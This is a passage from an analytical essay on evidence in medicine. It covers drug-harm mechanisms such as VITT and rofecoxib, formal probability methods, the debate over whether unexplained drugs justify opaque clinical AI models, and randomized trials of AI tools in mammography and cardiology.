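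Anton Pottegård and colleagues then estimated the risk more carefully by comparing about 280,000 vaccinated people in Denmark and Norway with the earlier population of the same countries. They counted 59 clots in veins where they expected 30, an excess of about 11 per 100,000 vaccinations, including 2.5 in the brain. *Arterial events, venous thromboembolism, thrombocytopenia, and bleeding after vaccination* cautions that closer monitoring of vaccinated people may have affected some of the other results. Publicity can affect clot counts in the same way. Higgins, Andrews and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome after COVID‐19 vaccination*, reduced this problem in England by studying the period before doctors recognized the syndrome. Their self-controlled design compared each patient's risk soon after vaccination with the same patient's risk at other times,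 so lasting traits such as sex and genes couldn't confound the result.

### Why the antibodies turn on the patient

The trigger for the harmful antibodies was unknown until five years after the first cases, when Wang, Schönborn and colleagues (2026), in *Adenoviral Inciting Antigen and Somatic Hypermutation in VITT*, traced them to protein VII, which sits inside the adenovirus and resembles part of PF4. Most people have had adenovirus infections, so the vaccine can reactivate immune cells that already make antibodies to this protein. These cells mutate as they multiply. In VITT, a mutation replaces one positively charged amino acid in the antibody with a negatively charged one, and the antibody then binds strongly to the positively charged PF4.

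Wang and colleagues found this mutation in all 21 patients whose antibodies they sequenced. They also made one of the antibodies in the laboratory and injected it into mice with human PF4. Thirteen of 15 mice developed clots, compared with only 3 of 12 given a version with the single mutation reversed. This is strong difference-making evidence about one step of a mechanism. Because the mice received ready-made antibodies, the experiment doesn't show how the vaccine leads a patient to produce them, and Wang and colleagues accept that other factors may be needed.

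An inherited gene variant also matters. Of 100 patients with VITT, 99 had it, compared with 20% to 60% of the general population, depending on ethnicity. But testing for the variant before vaccination would do little good. Suppose VITT affects 1 in 50,000 people and 60% carry the variant. A carrier's risk is then about 1 in 30,000, so a clinic would have to turn away about 30,000 carriers to prevent one case.

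The discovery is more useful for designing safer vaccines. *Human Adenovirus B3 Induced VITT* (Irsara, Benainouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-year-old boy who developed the same kind of antibody after an ordinary adenovirus infection. The antibodies recognize a stretch of 15 amino acids in protein VII. The boy's virus and the two vaccine viruses differ at only two of the 15 positions, so changing just those two probably wouldn't make a vaccine safe, and designers will have to look at the other 13.

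Regulators restricted the vaccines long before this was worked out. They had the case counts and timing and, within weeks, the middle part of the mechanism, from the antibodies to the clots. This was enough to decide who should get the vaccine, but not enough to make a better one.

### Rofecoxib and the naproxen theory

A believable mechanism delayed recognition of the heart attack risk from the painkiller rofecoxib. In 2000, Merck published the VIGOR trial, which compared rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Twenty people on rofecoxib and four on naproxen had heart attacks, but the published paper left out three of the twenty.

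Merck attributed the result to naproxen protecting people from heart attacks. This was pharmacologically sensible, because naproxen makes platelets less sticky, as aspirin does. But if rofecoxib had no effect on the heart, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, or at least about 40% after allowing for chance. Aspirin prevents only about a quarter of major vascular events in patients such as Mr Jones, so the mechanism, though real, was far too weak to explain the result.

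Another mechanism gave reason to expect the heart attacks. One of the two forms of cyclooxygenase helps platelets make a substance that causes clotting, and the other helps make prostacyclin, which opposes clotting. Aspirin and naproxen act on both forms, but rofecoxib blocks only the second. In 1999 Garret FitzGerald and colleagues reported that drugs of this type lower prostacyclin in healthy volunteers, which could make clots more likely.

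VIGOR couldn't show which of these explanations was right because it had no placebo group. *E-Synthesis* (De Pretis, Landes and Osimani, 2019) makes the general point that comparing two drugs whose effects are unknown can't show whether one helps or the other harms. The trial that led Merck to withdraw rofecoxib in 2004 settled the matter by comparing it with a placebo. Of the 1,287 people on rofecoxib, 46 had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. Peter Jüni and colleagues later pooled the earlier trials and concluded that the danger had been clear by the end of 2000.

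The argument about mechanisms hardly mattered to someone choosing between rofecoxib and naproxen. In VIGOR, patients on rofecoxib had 21 fewer cases of serious stomach trouble, such as major bleeding, and 16 more heart attacks than patients on naproxen. A patient could weigh those figures whichever explanation was right. The mechanism did matter for people whose alternative to rofecoxib was a painkiller without naproxen's supposed protection, or no painkiller at all.

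The prostacyclin theory was an incomplete guide to heart risk. In a large trial published in 2016, celecoxib, a related drug, was no worse for the heart at moderate doses than naproxen or ibuprofen.

### ACE inhibitors and COVID-19

In early 2020, many people worried about ACE inhibitors, which millions take for high blood pressure or heart failure. The coronavirus enters cells by attaching to a protein called ACE2. Some animal studies suggested that these drugs and a related class, angiotensin receptor blockers, increase the amount of ACE2, which might let the virus infect more cells. But ACE2 also breaks down a hormone that can damage the lungs, so the drugs might equally have protected patients. Both theories had some laboratory support, but neither showed what would happen to a patient.

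Heart specialists advised people to keep taking these drugs until better evidence came in. Researchers in Brazil then randomly assigned 659 hospitalized COVID-19 patients who were already on one of them to stop or continue for 30 days. Those who stopped spent an average of 21.9 days alive and out of the hospital, compared with 22.9 for those who continued, and just under 3% of each group died. A smaller international trial also found no benefit from stopping.

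These trials tested whether patients should stop a drug they were already taking. In a later trial, REMAP-CAP, doctors started critically ill patients on the drugs, and they probably did worse as a result. Any harm may have been unrelated to ACE2, since lowering blood pressure can itself be dangerous in patients that sick.

### Using mechanisms to prevent harm

Most of these errors came from predicting a final outcome from one part of how the body works, as happened with the heart drugs in the CAST trial. Mechanisms are more dependable when drug developers use them to decide what to check. *When I use a word . . . Mechanisms and evidence* (Aronson, 2016) lists preventing adverse reactions among the uses of well-supported mechanisms.

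Aronson and colleagues' paper on drug approval gives several examples of using mechanisms to assess drug harms. Some drugs disturb the heart's rhythm by blocking a potassium channel, so companies now routinely test new compounds on that channel and usually abandon those that block it. Doctors use genetic differences in liver enzymes to help predict which patients will clear a drug too slowly. In 2016 British advisers considered dimethyl fumarate, a psoriasis drug that alters white blood cells. Related treatments for multiple sclerosis had raised concerns about a fatal viral brain disease, and the advisers wanted more studies of how dimethyl fumarate might cause harm. European regulators approved the drug in 2017.

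The same paper describes uses for mechanisms throughout drug approval, including setting doses, testing whether tablets stay stable in storage, judging whether trial results apply to other patients, and extending a license to a new disease. Its main recommendation is that approval committees receive a written analysis of mechanisms before they meet, as they already do for trials. This seems sensible because, according to Aronson and colleagues, mechanisms now come up mostly in the opinions of experts at the meeting, which others have little chance to check.

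Mechanisms can also suggest which patients a drug harms, but the suggestion needs testing. After dalcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, failed in a large trial, a genetic analysis suggested that it cut cardiovascular events by 39% in people with one gene variant and raised them by 27% in people with another. When researchers ran a new trial in people with the favorable variant, the reduction was only 12%, which could have been due to chance.

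### Putting a number on the evidence

Regulators usually combine reports, trials and laboratory work by discussion. De Pretis and colleagues propose a formal method, E-Synthesis, which calculates the probability that a drug causes a particular harm. It uses indicators based on Hill's viewpoints, such as a dose-response relationship, the right timing, a difference between groups in a trial, and a mechanism. Each study raises or lowers the probability that an indicator is present, by an amount that depends partly on the study's size, design and funding. The indicators in turn raise or lower the probability that the drug causes the harm.

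They illustrate it with the disputed claim that paracetamol (acetaminophen) causes asthma, starting from a probability of 1%:

| Evidence added | Probability that paracetamol causes asthma |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| Laboratory evidence for two possible mechanisms | 2.0% |
| A trial in 27,065 children that found no clear difference from ibuprofen | 0.7% |
| A study linking frequent use in late pregnancy to wheezing in the child | 15% |
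| Nine further studies | 72% |

De Pretis and colleagues chose the studies to show how the method works, not to settle the question, and they warn against taking the final figure seriously. That figure also depends heavily on the starting point. Starting at 0.1% instead of 1% gives a final figure of 20%.

The laboratory evidence makes so little difference because the method assumes that a mechanism has a 50% chance of existing even if the drug doesn't cause the harm, since so many things in the body are connected. If the drug does cause the harm, the method assumes that a mechanism is certain to exist. Even conclusive proof of a mechanism can therefore only double the odds, so this evidence alone can raise the probability from 1% to about 2% at most.

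That is reasonable for paracetamol, because a chemist can propose several ways the drug might irritate the airways, but it is far too low for VITT. Antibodies that activate platelets through PF4 are very rare in people who haven't taken heparin, so finding them in patient after patient would be very unlikely if the vaccine weren't the cause. If the chance of that were 1% rather than 50%, the finding would multiply the odds that the vaccine was the cause by 100. Such a scheme is useful because it makes people state these assumptions, but no single fixed value suits every mechanism.

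### Whether a suspected harm needs less evidence than a benefit

Many people think, with good reason, that regulators should act on a suspected harm with less evidence than they would require for a benefit. Trials are usually designed to detect benefits and are too small to detect rare harms, so a trial that finds no harm is only weak evidence that a drug is safe. De Pretis and colleagues add that companies have an incentive to hide harms, and cite rofecoxib as an example of a sponsor influencing the evaluation of a drug's safety.

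But these are reasons for reading the evidence differently, not for lowering the standard of proof. Whether a drug causes clots is the same sort of question as whether it prevents them. What can differ is how sure a regulator needs to be before doing something about it. E-Synthesis supplies only a probability, and *New Insights in Computational Methods for Pharmacovigilance* explains that an agency would have to combine it with the size of the harms and benefits. If p is the probability that the drug causes the harm, H is the damage if it does, and B is the benefit that patients would lose without the drug, the agency should stop using it when

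p × H > B, or p > B/H.

Rough figures for the AstraZeneca vaccine show how much this threshold can vary. Suppose VITT affects 1 in 50,000 vaccinated people and kills a fifth of those affected, or four per million vaccinated. Suppose 2% of unvaccinated people would catch COVID-19 over the next few months, and the vaccine prevents 80% of COVID-19 deaths.

| Age | Deaths among infected people | Deaths prevented per million vaccinated | Deaths from VITT per million, if the vaccine causes it | Probability at which to stop |
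|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.6 | 4 | 40% |
| 70 | 1 in 50 | 320 | 4 | Never |

On these figures, a regulator should stop offering the vaccine to 25-year-olds even if the vaccine probably doesn't cause the harm. For 70-year-olds, the regulator should continue even if the vaccine certainly causes it. If another vaccine is immediately available, B shrinks to whatever is lost by switching, and a slight suspicion may be enough to justify stopping at any age. Norway had other vaccines and few infections in March 2021, so it could reasonably stop sooner than a country with full hospitals and no other vaccine.

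The claim that harms need less evidence is therefore right when people can easily do without the drug or replace it, as most users of rofecoxib could, but not when stopping is itself dangerous. For example, a patient with heart failure who stopped taking her ACE inhibitor in March 2020 because of a theory about ACE2 accepted a known risk to avoid one that nobody had yet shown to exist.

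## Whether unexplained drugs are a precedent for opaque models

Regulators approve some drugs before anyone can say how they help. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that hospitals could accept opaque models on similar grounds. Critics had said that doctors shouldn't act on a prediction nobody can explain. London replied that doctors had prescribed aspirin for most of a century, and lithium for half of one, without being able to explain those either. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of 34 publications, treats him as the figurehead of one side of the debate and finds no consensus. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

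1. Medicine rightly accepts some treatments because tests show that they work, although nobody knows how.
2. Opaque models are like those treatments in the respects that matter.
3. So an opaque model's tested accuracy can justify doctors in using it.

London argues that medicine has to rely on testing because doctors can't calculate whether a drug will work the way an engineer can calculate whether a bridge will hold. By his figures, about nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved. He thinks we have to rely on testing for models too, and that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate ones is a "lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something else in return.

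### What the drug cases support

The drug cases show that doctors can use a drug without knowing in detail how it works, but not that they can ignore whether a mechanism is possible. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia that other drugs haven't helped, acts on receptors for dopamine, serotonin, histamine and other substances. According to the Timmerman Report, a biotechnology news site, researchers still debate how it works after more than fifty years. But it's plausible that a chemical which acts on so many receptors could affect the mind. A 30C homeopathic pill has no comparably plausible mechanism, because it is so diluted that it almost certainly contains none of the original substance.

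Some models are more like the pill. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) describes a 2020 study in which a model seemed to detect 32 types of cancer from microbial DNA in tissue samples, with 95% to 100% accuracy. Some of the microbes had never been found in humans, and some belonged to groups that live in extreme environments. In 2023 another team showed the findings were invalid. Much of the supposed microbial DNA was probably human, since databases of microbial genomes contain many mislabeled human sequences. A biologist could have become suspicious from the list of microbes alone, without knowing how the model computed its answers.

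London could accept all this, because he objects to requiring an explanation, not to using what biologists already know. So his first premise is true if it means that good evidence about outcomes can be enough when nothing else makes the result hard to believe.

Predictions need even less support than treatments do. A sailor can rely on a falling barometer to predict a storm, even though it doesn't cause the storm, as long as the connection between them stays the same. Similarly, a model that only predicts who will fall ill doesn't need to identify causes. But doctors usually want a prediction to help them decide what to do, and for that they need to know more than who will fall ill.

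### Two things called the mechanism

*Beyond Black-Box AI* (2025), a paper on dementia care, objects that nobody can follow how the millions of numbers inside an opaque model lead to its prediction, and that clinicians learn nothing about the disease from the prediction. The first objection is about the model's computation from the patient's data to the output. The second is about the process in the patient that connects what the data record with what happens to her. People can understand the computation without understanding the process in the patient, and vice versa.

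| | People can follow the computation | People can't follow the computation |
|---|---|---|
| **Process in the patient largely understood** | A formula that estimates kidney function from a blood test | A neural network that finds diabetic eye disease in photographs |
| **Process in the patient poorly understood** | A points score for how likely a patient is to return to the hospital | A neural network that predicts suicide attempts from medical records |

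London gives an example of a computation that people can follow without learning anything about the patient. A model that predicts which patients will return to the hospital may treat a negative cocaine test as a sign of higher risk. A doctor who learns this still doesn't know how the test result relates to the patient's illness, or what to change.

Nobody knows the process by which lithium works in the patient. Critics of opaque models are mostly troubled by the computation, and a drug has nothing that corresponds to it. Ratti and Zuchowski reply that both the process and the computation may involve millions of interacting parts, too many for anyone to follow. That is a fair comparison of how hard the two are to understand, but not knowing them leads to different worries. A model may have picked up on the wrong thing. For example, some models that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays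 had learned differences between the sets of images, probably including how the patients were positioned. A doctor who gives lithium to someone with bipolar disorder has no similar worry, because she chose the patient herself and knows her reasons.

In another way, models are easier to study than drugs. Nobody can observe the same patient with and without lithium at the same time, but anyone with access to a model can change a patient's recorded age, rerun the model and compare the two outputs. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) recommends letting users do this. The comparison shows how the model's output depends on age, but the patient's risk may depend on age differently.

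### The pneumonia model and the patients with asthma

A well-known case from the 1990s shows why a correct prediction may be a poor guide to treatment. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients, they had an 86% chance of ranking a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor, compared with 50% for guessing and 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each feature of the patient.

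Another system in the project, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which brought their death rate below average. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, but they worried about similar patterns that they couldn't see. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care, and a network might then recommend sending them home. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but let them find the weight for asthma and change it.

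The networks estimated how likely patients were to die under the care they usually got. To decide whom to send home, a hospital needs to know what would happen to them *there*. In the notation of potential outcomes, a model trained on past records estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome of patients with features X. The hospital needs to compare E[Y(home) | X] with E[Y(hospital) | X]. With invented figures, the difference might look like this:

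| | Die under usual care | Would die if sent home | Extra deaths per 100 sent home |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma (usually intensive care) | 5% | 25% | 20 |
| Without asthma (usually an ordinary ward) | 10% | 12% | 2 |

Even a perfectly accurate model would rate the patients with asthma as safer, so a hospital that followed it would send them home first, although this would put them at the greatest risk. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal the danger, because the patients with asthma in those records also received intensive care.

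London argues that the model wasn't biased, since it correctly identified who was likely to die under standard care. He concludes from the case that hospitals should use a model only for the decision it was tested for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, agrees that such a model is correct for an insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

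They disagree about how to find such problems in time. Ratti and Zuchowski think it would have helped to document that the data reflected the aggressive care these patients got. That is probably right for asthma, but someone has to think of each such pattern before documenting it. When Caruana and colleagues trained a newer readable model on 9,847 of the patients, it also rated people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk. The researchers suspected the same cause, but only because they could see the pattern in the model. This is a strong argument for readable models as a way to find mistakes, but it doesn't show that doctors should distrust every prediction they can't explain.

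The case also shows a gap between London's first premise and his conclusion. Trials of lithium measured whether patients who took it relapsed less often. The equivalent for a model is a trial that measures whether patients do better when their doctors use it. Accuracy is more like a surrogate endpoint, such as the number of extra heartbeats for the antiarrhythmic drugs. It can be enough to establish a benefit only when doctors already know how the remaining steps lead from an accurate result to a better outcome. For example, if treating diabetic eye disease saves sight, then a model that finds more of it should help, provided that the extra cases are like those in the treatment trials and that patients do get treated.

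London wants trials that compare a model with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients before hospitals adopt it. The drug cases support that proposal much better than they support the claim that accuracy is enough. But many models have not met his standard. Babic and colleagues reported in 2021 that most medical AI devices had reached the American market by showing that they were substantially equivalent to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial.

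### A fixed molecule and a changing model

Ratti and Zuchowski borrow an idea from London and his colleague Jonathan Kimmelman, that a drug by itself is not a treatment. Trials test a molecule together with a dose, a schedule, a kind of patient and an outcome, and show roughly how far doctors can depart from these before the benefit disappears. Ratti and Zuchowski propose that developers describe a model in the same way, by stating what data and equipment it needs, who should use it, how well it performs for different groups, and what decision it is for.

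They call the comparison with drugs a "generative" analogy, one that suggests a way of doing research. They contrast it with a predictive analogy, such as the 18th-century argument that Mars probably has life because it resembles the Earth in other ways. This makes London's argument more modest and easier to defend. If drugs and models are both opaque, the methods that worked for drugs are worth trying on models, but the resemblance can't guarantee that they will work.

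One reason unexplained drugs might not be a precedent for opaque models is that a molecule stays the same. The lithium in a tablet today is identical to what John Cade gave his patients in the 1940s. A company can retrain a model overnight, and then any earlier trial was of a different product. London could answer that a chemist who alters a molecule also has a new drug to test, and that a hospital can insist on a fixed version of a model. But the data a fixed model receives may still change. Suppose a model has learned to recognize COVID-19 partly from loss of smell, and the virus then mutates so that fewer patients have that symptom. The unchanged model will miss more cases.

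Drugs can also lose their effect, as antibiotics do when bacteria become resistant. But microbiologists know what to look for and can test for resistance in a dish. Ratti and Zuchowski point out that people can foresee that a new variant will mislead a model only if they know which symptoms the model uses, or can connect what it has learned with what they know about the disease. This is a practical reason to understand the model's computation, and it has no close parallel in the case of lithium.

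Rare failures are also much easier to find before release in a model than in a drug. A developer can run a model on 300,000 stored scans without endangering anyone. If it never makes a certain kind of mistake, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 100,000 on the rate of that mistake. No company could give a new drug to that many people before approval. But the test covers only the kinds of patients and scanners in the archive, and only mistakes that the records can reveal.

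After release, a drug's harms are often easier to notice than a model's errors. The clots that followed the AstraZeneca vaccine were so unusual that Norwegian doctors noticed them within weeks. If a model misses a tumor, the patient has the same tumor she would have had anyway, and her doctors may never suspect the model. Finding the error requires comparing the model's outputs with later diagnoses. A faulty update can also reach every hospital on the same day. London calls for continuing audits, and *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) calls for detailed monitoring after release. The comparison with drugs suggests that models need such monitoring even more than drugs do, because doctors are less likely to notice a model's failures on their own.

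### What a doctor can tell the patient

In a 2023 reply to London, the philosopher Berman Chan argues that doctors owe their patients explanations. Chan cites the American Medical Association's code of ethics to argue that doctors must treat patients effectively and respect their dignity and autonomy, which requires being able to explain a diagnosis or recommendation. Patients who understand the reasons are more likely to accept bad news and to keep taking a drug with unpleasant side effects. Chan therefore allows doctors to use an opaque model only when they can confirm its answer themselves, as a writer does with a spellchecker, or when the patient is so badly off that there is little to lose.

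Chan thinks lithium is a poor precedent for opaque models because a doctor who prescribes it knows why she chose it. She can tell her patient that he has unstable moods and that trials have shown how often lithium helps people of similar age and background, without knowing what lithium does inside a cell. When an opaque model recommends a treatment, nobody knows the reasons for choosing it for that patient.

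This difference is real, but Chan overstates it. The 2025 review of explainability argues that a doctor can compare her patient with the people in the model's training data, just as she compares him with the participants in a trial. Chan objects that this comparison wouldn't show how much weight the model gave to his age. But a trial that reports only an average benefit doesn't show how much age matters to lithium's effect either. The doctor could also tell her patient, "Of the last thousand patients to whom this model gave a score like yours, 800 had the disease," which is about as informative as much of what doctors say about drugs.

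The review's other comparison, with idiopathic illnesses, is weaker. It points out that doctors diagnose these illnesses without knowing their cause, and that nobody thinks this prevents patients from consenting to treatment. But a doctor who makes such a diagnosis can still list the symptoms and test results behind it. She doesn't know the process in the patient that causes the illness, whereas Chan's complaint is about the model's computation.

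Chan's argument is strongest when a model recommends a treatment that nobody has tested for the patient's condition. The lithium precedent doesn't apply in that case, because lithium has been tested in trials. London should agree, since by his own standard the recommendation is an idea worth testing.

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, reaches a narrower conclusion than Chan. He accepts that thorough testing can sometimes justify a doctor in relying on an opaque output, but thinks more is necessary when doctor and patient decide together. In an example he borrows, a model recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed, and her doctor can't say why this is better than the alternatives. She needs to know more than that the model is usually right. Most of all, she needs to know how women like her have fared after each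 operation. If trials have shown this, the doctor can tell her without explaining the model's computation, and explaining it wouldn't make up for missing trial results.

Some patients will still want an explanation for its own sake. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025, first published in 2019) concedes that the opacity of models is no different from other gaps in medical knowledge if only health outcomes count, but adds that explanations have become more important to patients as medicine has become less paternalistic. London can reply that many patients would rather have the more accurate diagnosis. That is probably true, but it still leaves explanation as something to weigh against accuracy, and patients may weigh the two differently.

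### Readable models and explanations after the fact

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2024), accept that the drug parallel is a powerful reply to anyone who would ban opaque models altogether. But they object that a model helps patients only if people use it well. Doctors often reject advice from an algorithm, especially one that seems opaque or that they have seen make a mistake. A less accurate model that doctors understand may therefore do more good.

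Suppose doctors alone are right 80% of the time. An opaque model is right 95% of the time, but doctors follow it in only half of cases, regardless of whether it is right. With its help, they are right 87.5% of the time. If a readable model is right 90% of the time and doctors follow it in nine cases out of ten, they are right 89% of the time. Doctors might learn to trust the opaque model after seeing good trial results, as many eventually did with lithium, and then it would be the better choice. London can also reply that his trials would settle the matter, because they would test each model as real doctors use it. He rejects a blanket preference for simple models, and Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reject one for accurate models, so their positions are closer than the phrase "lethal prejudice" suggests.

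It is also unclear how much accuracy is lost by requiring a readable model. The 2025 review argues that requiring explanations can never improve the best possible performance, because explainable models are only some of all possible models. That is true in principle, but hospitals can choose only among existing models. On the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues' readable model scored 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, a common and much less readable method. The loss may be greater for images, where a readable rule about millions of pixels is hard to write.

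Many developers hope to avoid the choice by adding an explanation afterward. A second program studies the opaque model's inputs and outputs and produces a simpler account of them, such as a heat map showing which parts of an X-ray mattered most. Babic and colleagues argue that this adds little, because the simpler account can't match the model exactly (if it did, it could replace the model), and a tiny change in an image can produce a very different explanation. They say doctors are left with "ersatz understanding", a false sense that they know what the model is doing. Miriam Solomon's warning about mechanisms applies here too, since a heat map over a lung can seem as complete as the story about extra heartbeats did. Babic and colleagues would rather have regulators ask for clinical trials. They observe that many physicians trust an approved drug without knowing much about its trials, let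 alone its mechanism.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring reply that an explanation can be useful without being exact. In one study, people who saw inexact explanations were better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input. In another, radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with heat maps than with the opaque model's output alone, partly because they were better at telling when to overrule the model. But they also cite studies in which explanations made people rely too much on a model or made people and models working together less accurate, and one in which the explanations looked reassuring even for an untrained model. The benefit seems to depend on the task and the kind of explanation, so developers should test explanations as they would any other part of the tool.

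Babic and colleagues make an exception for models that help to ration care. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses a model's estimate of kidney damage to decide who gets one, they would require a readable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because the patients who lose out are entitled to know how the hospital decided. The drug precedent is little help here, because a trial can show whether lithium prevents episodes but not whether a model's way of choosing between two patients is fair.

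## What randomized trials of clinical AI tools have shown

London wants researchers to test models in trials that measure how patients fare, but at first few did. Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, report that in 2020 the cardiologist Eric Topol could find only seven completed randomized trials of AI tools in real clinics. A few years later, Han, Acosta and colleagues found 86, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*. Some trials published since then are very large, and a few have counted deaths.

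### What such a trial compares

A trial of a clinical AI tool randomly assigns whether clinicians work with the model, whereas a drug trial randomly assigns the treatment itself. When the model is used, it reads a scan or a record and a clinician sees its output, which may or may not change what she does. Genin and Grote describe the model's role as "causally upstream of treatment". The model can help a patient only if somebody acts on its output and the action helps.

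Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients are about to get much worse, and a model flags 40 of them. The staff would have noticed 25 of the 40 anyway. Doctors act on the warning for 10 of the other 15, and earlier treatment saves a fifth of those 10. A trial would find two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. If doctors acted on all 15 warnings, there would be three fewer deaths, with no change to the model. If they ignored every warning, the trial would find no benefit, however accurate the model was.

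In the average treatment effect that these trials estimate, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], Y(1) is the outcome for a patient whose clinicians work with the model. That outcome depends on the staff, the free beds and the available treatments as well as the software. A positive result is a reason to adopt that way of working, but it doesn't show that any one prediction was true or well grounded. A model might flag patients because of the scanner their ward uses. If the sickest patients happened to be on that ward, its alerts could still save lives.

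### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast screening. MASAI, a trial led from Lund University, tested whether AI could take over part of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read the mammograms with high scores, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists.

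Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson reported the main result of a randomized trial of AI-supported mammography screening in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* gives the counts behind that result. Each group had about 53,000 women.

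| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Share found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers at screening with 44% less reading, a large reduction in workload for a specialty that is short of staff.

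The trial's primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening, or within two years of a woman's final screening. These cancers tend to be aggressive, so a good screening program should have few of them. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

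MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which means that the researchers set out to show that the new method was not much worse than the old one. They would count AI support as non-inferior if the data ruled out a rate of interval cancers more than 20% higher than with the old method. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18% higher, so AI support passed, though not by much. This result is useful because AI support needs much less of the radiologists' time.

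Many people reported a stronger result. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, headlined its *MASAI RCT* (2026) with a "12% reduction in interval cancer rate". Allegretto wrote in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that AI support reduces these cancers by 12%. There were 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support (82 versus 93), but the trial doesn't show that AI support *caused* a reduction, because its results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If AI support made no difference, about 41% of such trials would show a gap at least this large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 12%, researchers would need more than half a million women in each group.

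The same goes for the 27% drop in aggressive subtypes, from 59 cases to 43. A rough confidence interval runs from about 50% fewer cases to 8% more, and Gommers and colleagues report the drop only descriptively.

The rise in sensitivity is better evidence of an improvement, since chance would produce a difference that large only about 3% of the time. But whether it is an improvement depends on what the extra cancers were. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of women with cancer, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more cases in the AI group, with 76 more found at screening and 11 fewer afterward. Some of those 65 women would probably have had their cancer found at a later screening, and finding it sooner may help them. Others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning their cancer was growing so slowly that it would never have caused trouble. Both kinds of detection raise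 sensitivity. Even if the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity to 78%.

According to Lund University, the additional cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. Screening is meant to catch such cancers, but some overdiagnosed cancers look the same. The women's next screening could help show how many of the additional cancers were overdiagnosed, because if AI support mostly found cancers early, fewer should be left to find in that group.

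Nobody knows yet whether AI support prevents deaths from breast cancer. MASAI didn't measure deaths, and mammography trials that did measure them had to follow women for many years. Interval cancers are a surrogate for deaths, but a much closer one than the extra heartbeats in CAST, because an interval cancer is itself a serious harm.

### A stethoscope that doctors seldom used

*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) tested a stethoscope that records the heart's sounds and electrical activity for 15 seconds. Three algorithms check the recording for signs of a weakened left ventricle, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm) or valve disease. The researchers randomly assigned 205 British general practices, with 1.55 million registered patients, to get the stethoscopes and training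 or to carry on as usual.

After a year, practices with the stethoscopes were not diagnosing heart failure more often than practices without them (rate ratio 0.94, confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02).

The stethoscopes had little chance to make a difference. The 972 clinicians who used them recorded 12,725 examinations, or about one each per month, so they examined at most 1.8% of their practices' patients. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Medcalf quotes one of the researchers as saying that use declined in some practices because the device added steps and didn't work well with their electronic records.

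The researchers also compared patients examined with the device to those who weren't. The first group had nearly twice as many new diagnoses of heart failure and three times as many of irregular heart rhythms. Medcalf reports this as a sign that the device performed well. But the trial's published protocol let clinicians use the stethoscope at their own discretion, and a doctor is more likely to use it when a patient is breathless. Such patients would get more heart diagnoses with any stethoscope.

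The randomized result is a rough check on this claim. Suppose the examined patients had five times the average risk of a heart failure diagnosis, and the device doubled the number of cases doctors found among them. Total diagnoses in those practices would then have risen by about 9%, but the trial's interval makes a rise of more than 2% unlikely. So either doctors mostly used the device on patients at ordinary risk, which would be odd, or the device fell well short of doubling detection.

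The trial clearly shows that handing out these stethoscopes to busy practices doesn't help. It provides much less evidence about how well the algorithms detect heart disease, just as the trial in Guinea-Bissau, where 3% of people wore their masks, provided little evidence about how well masks work.

### Alerts that may have saved lives

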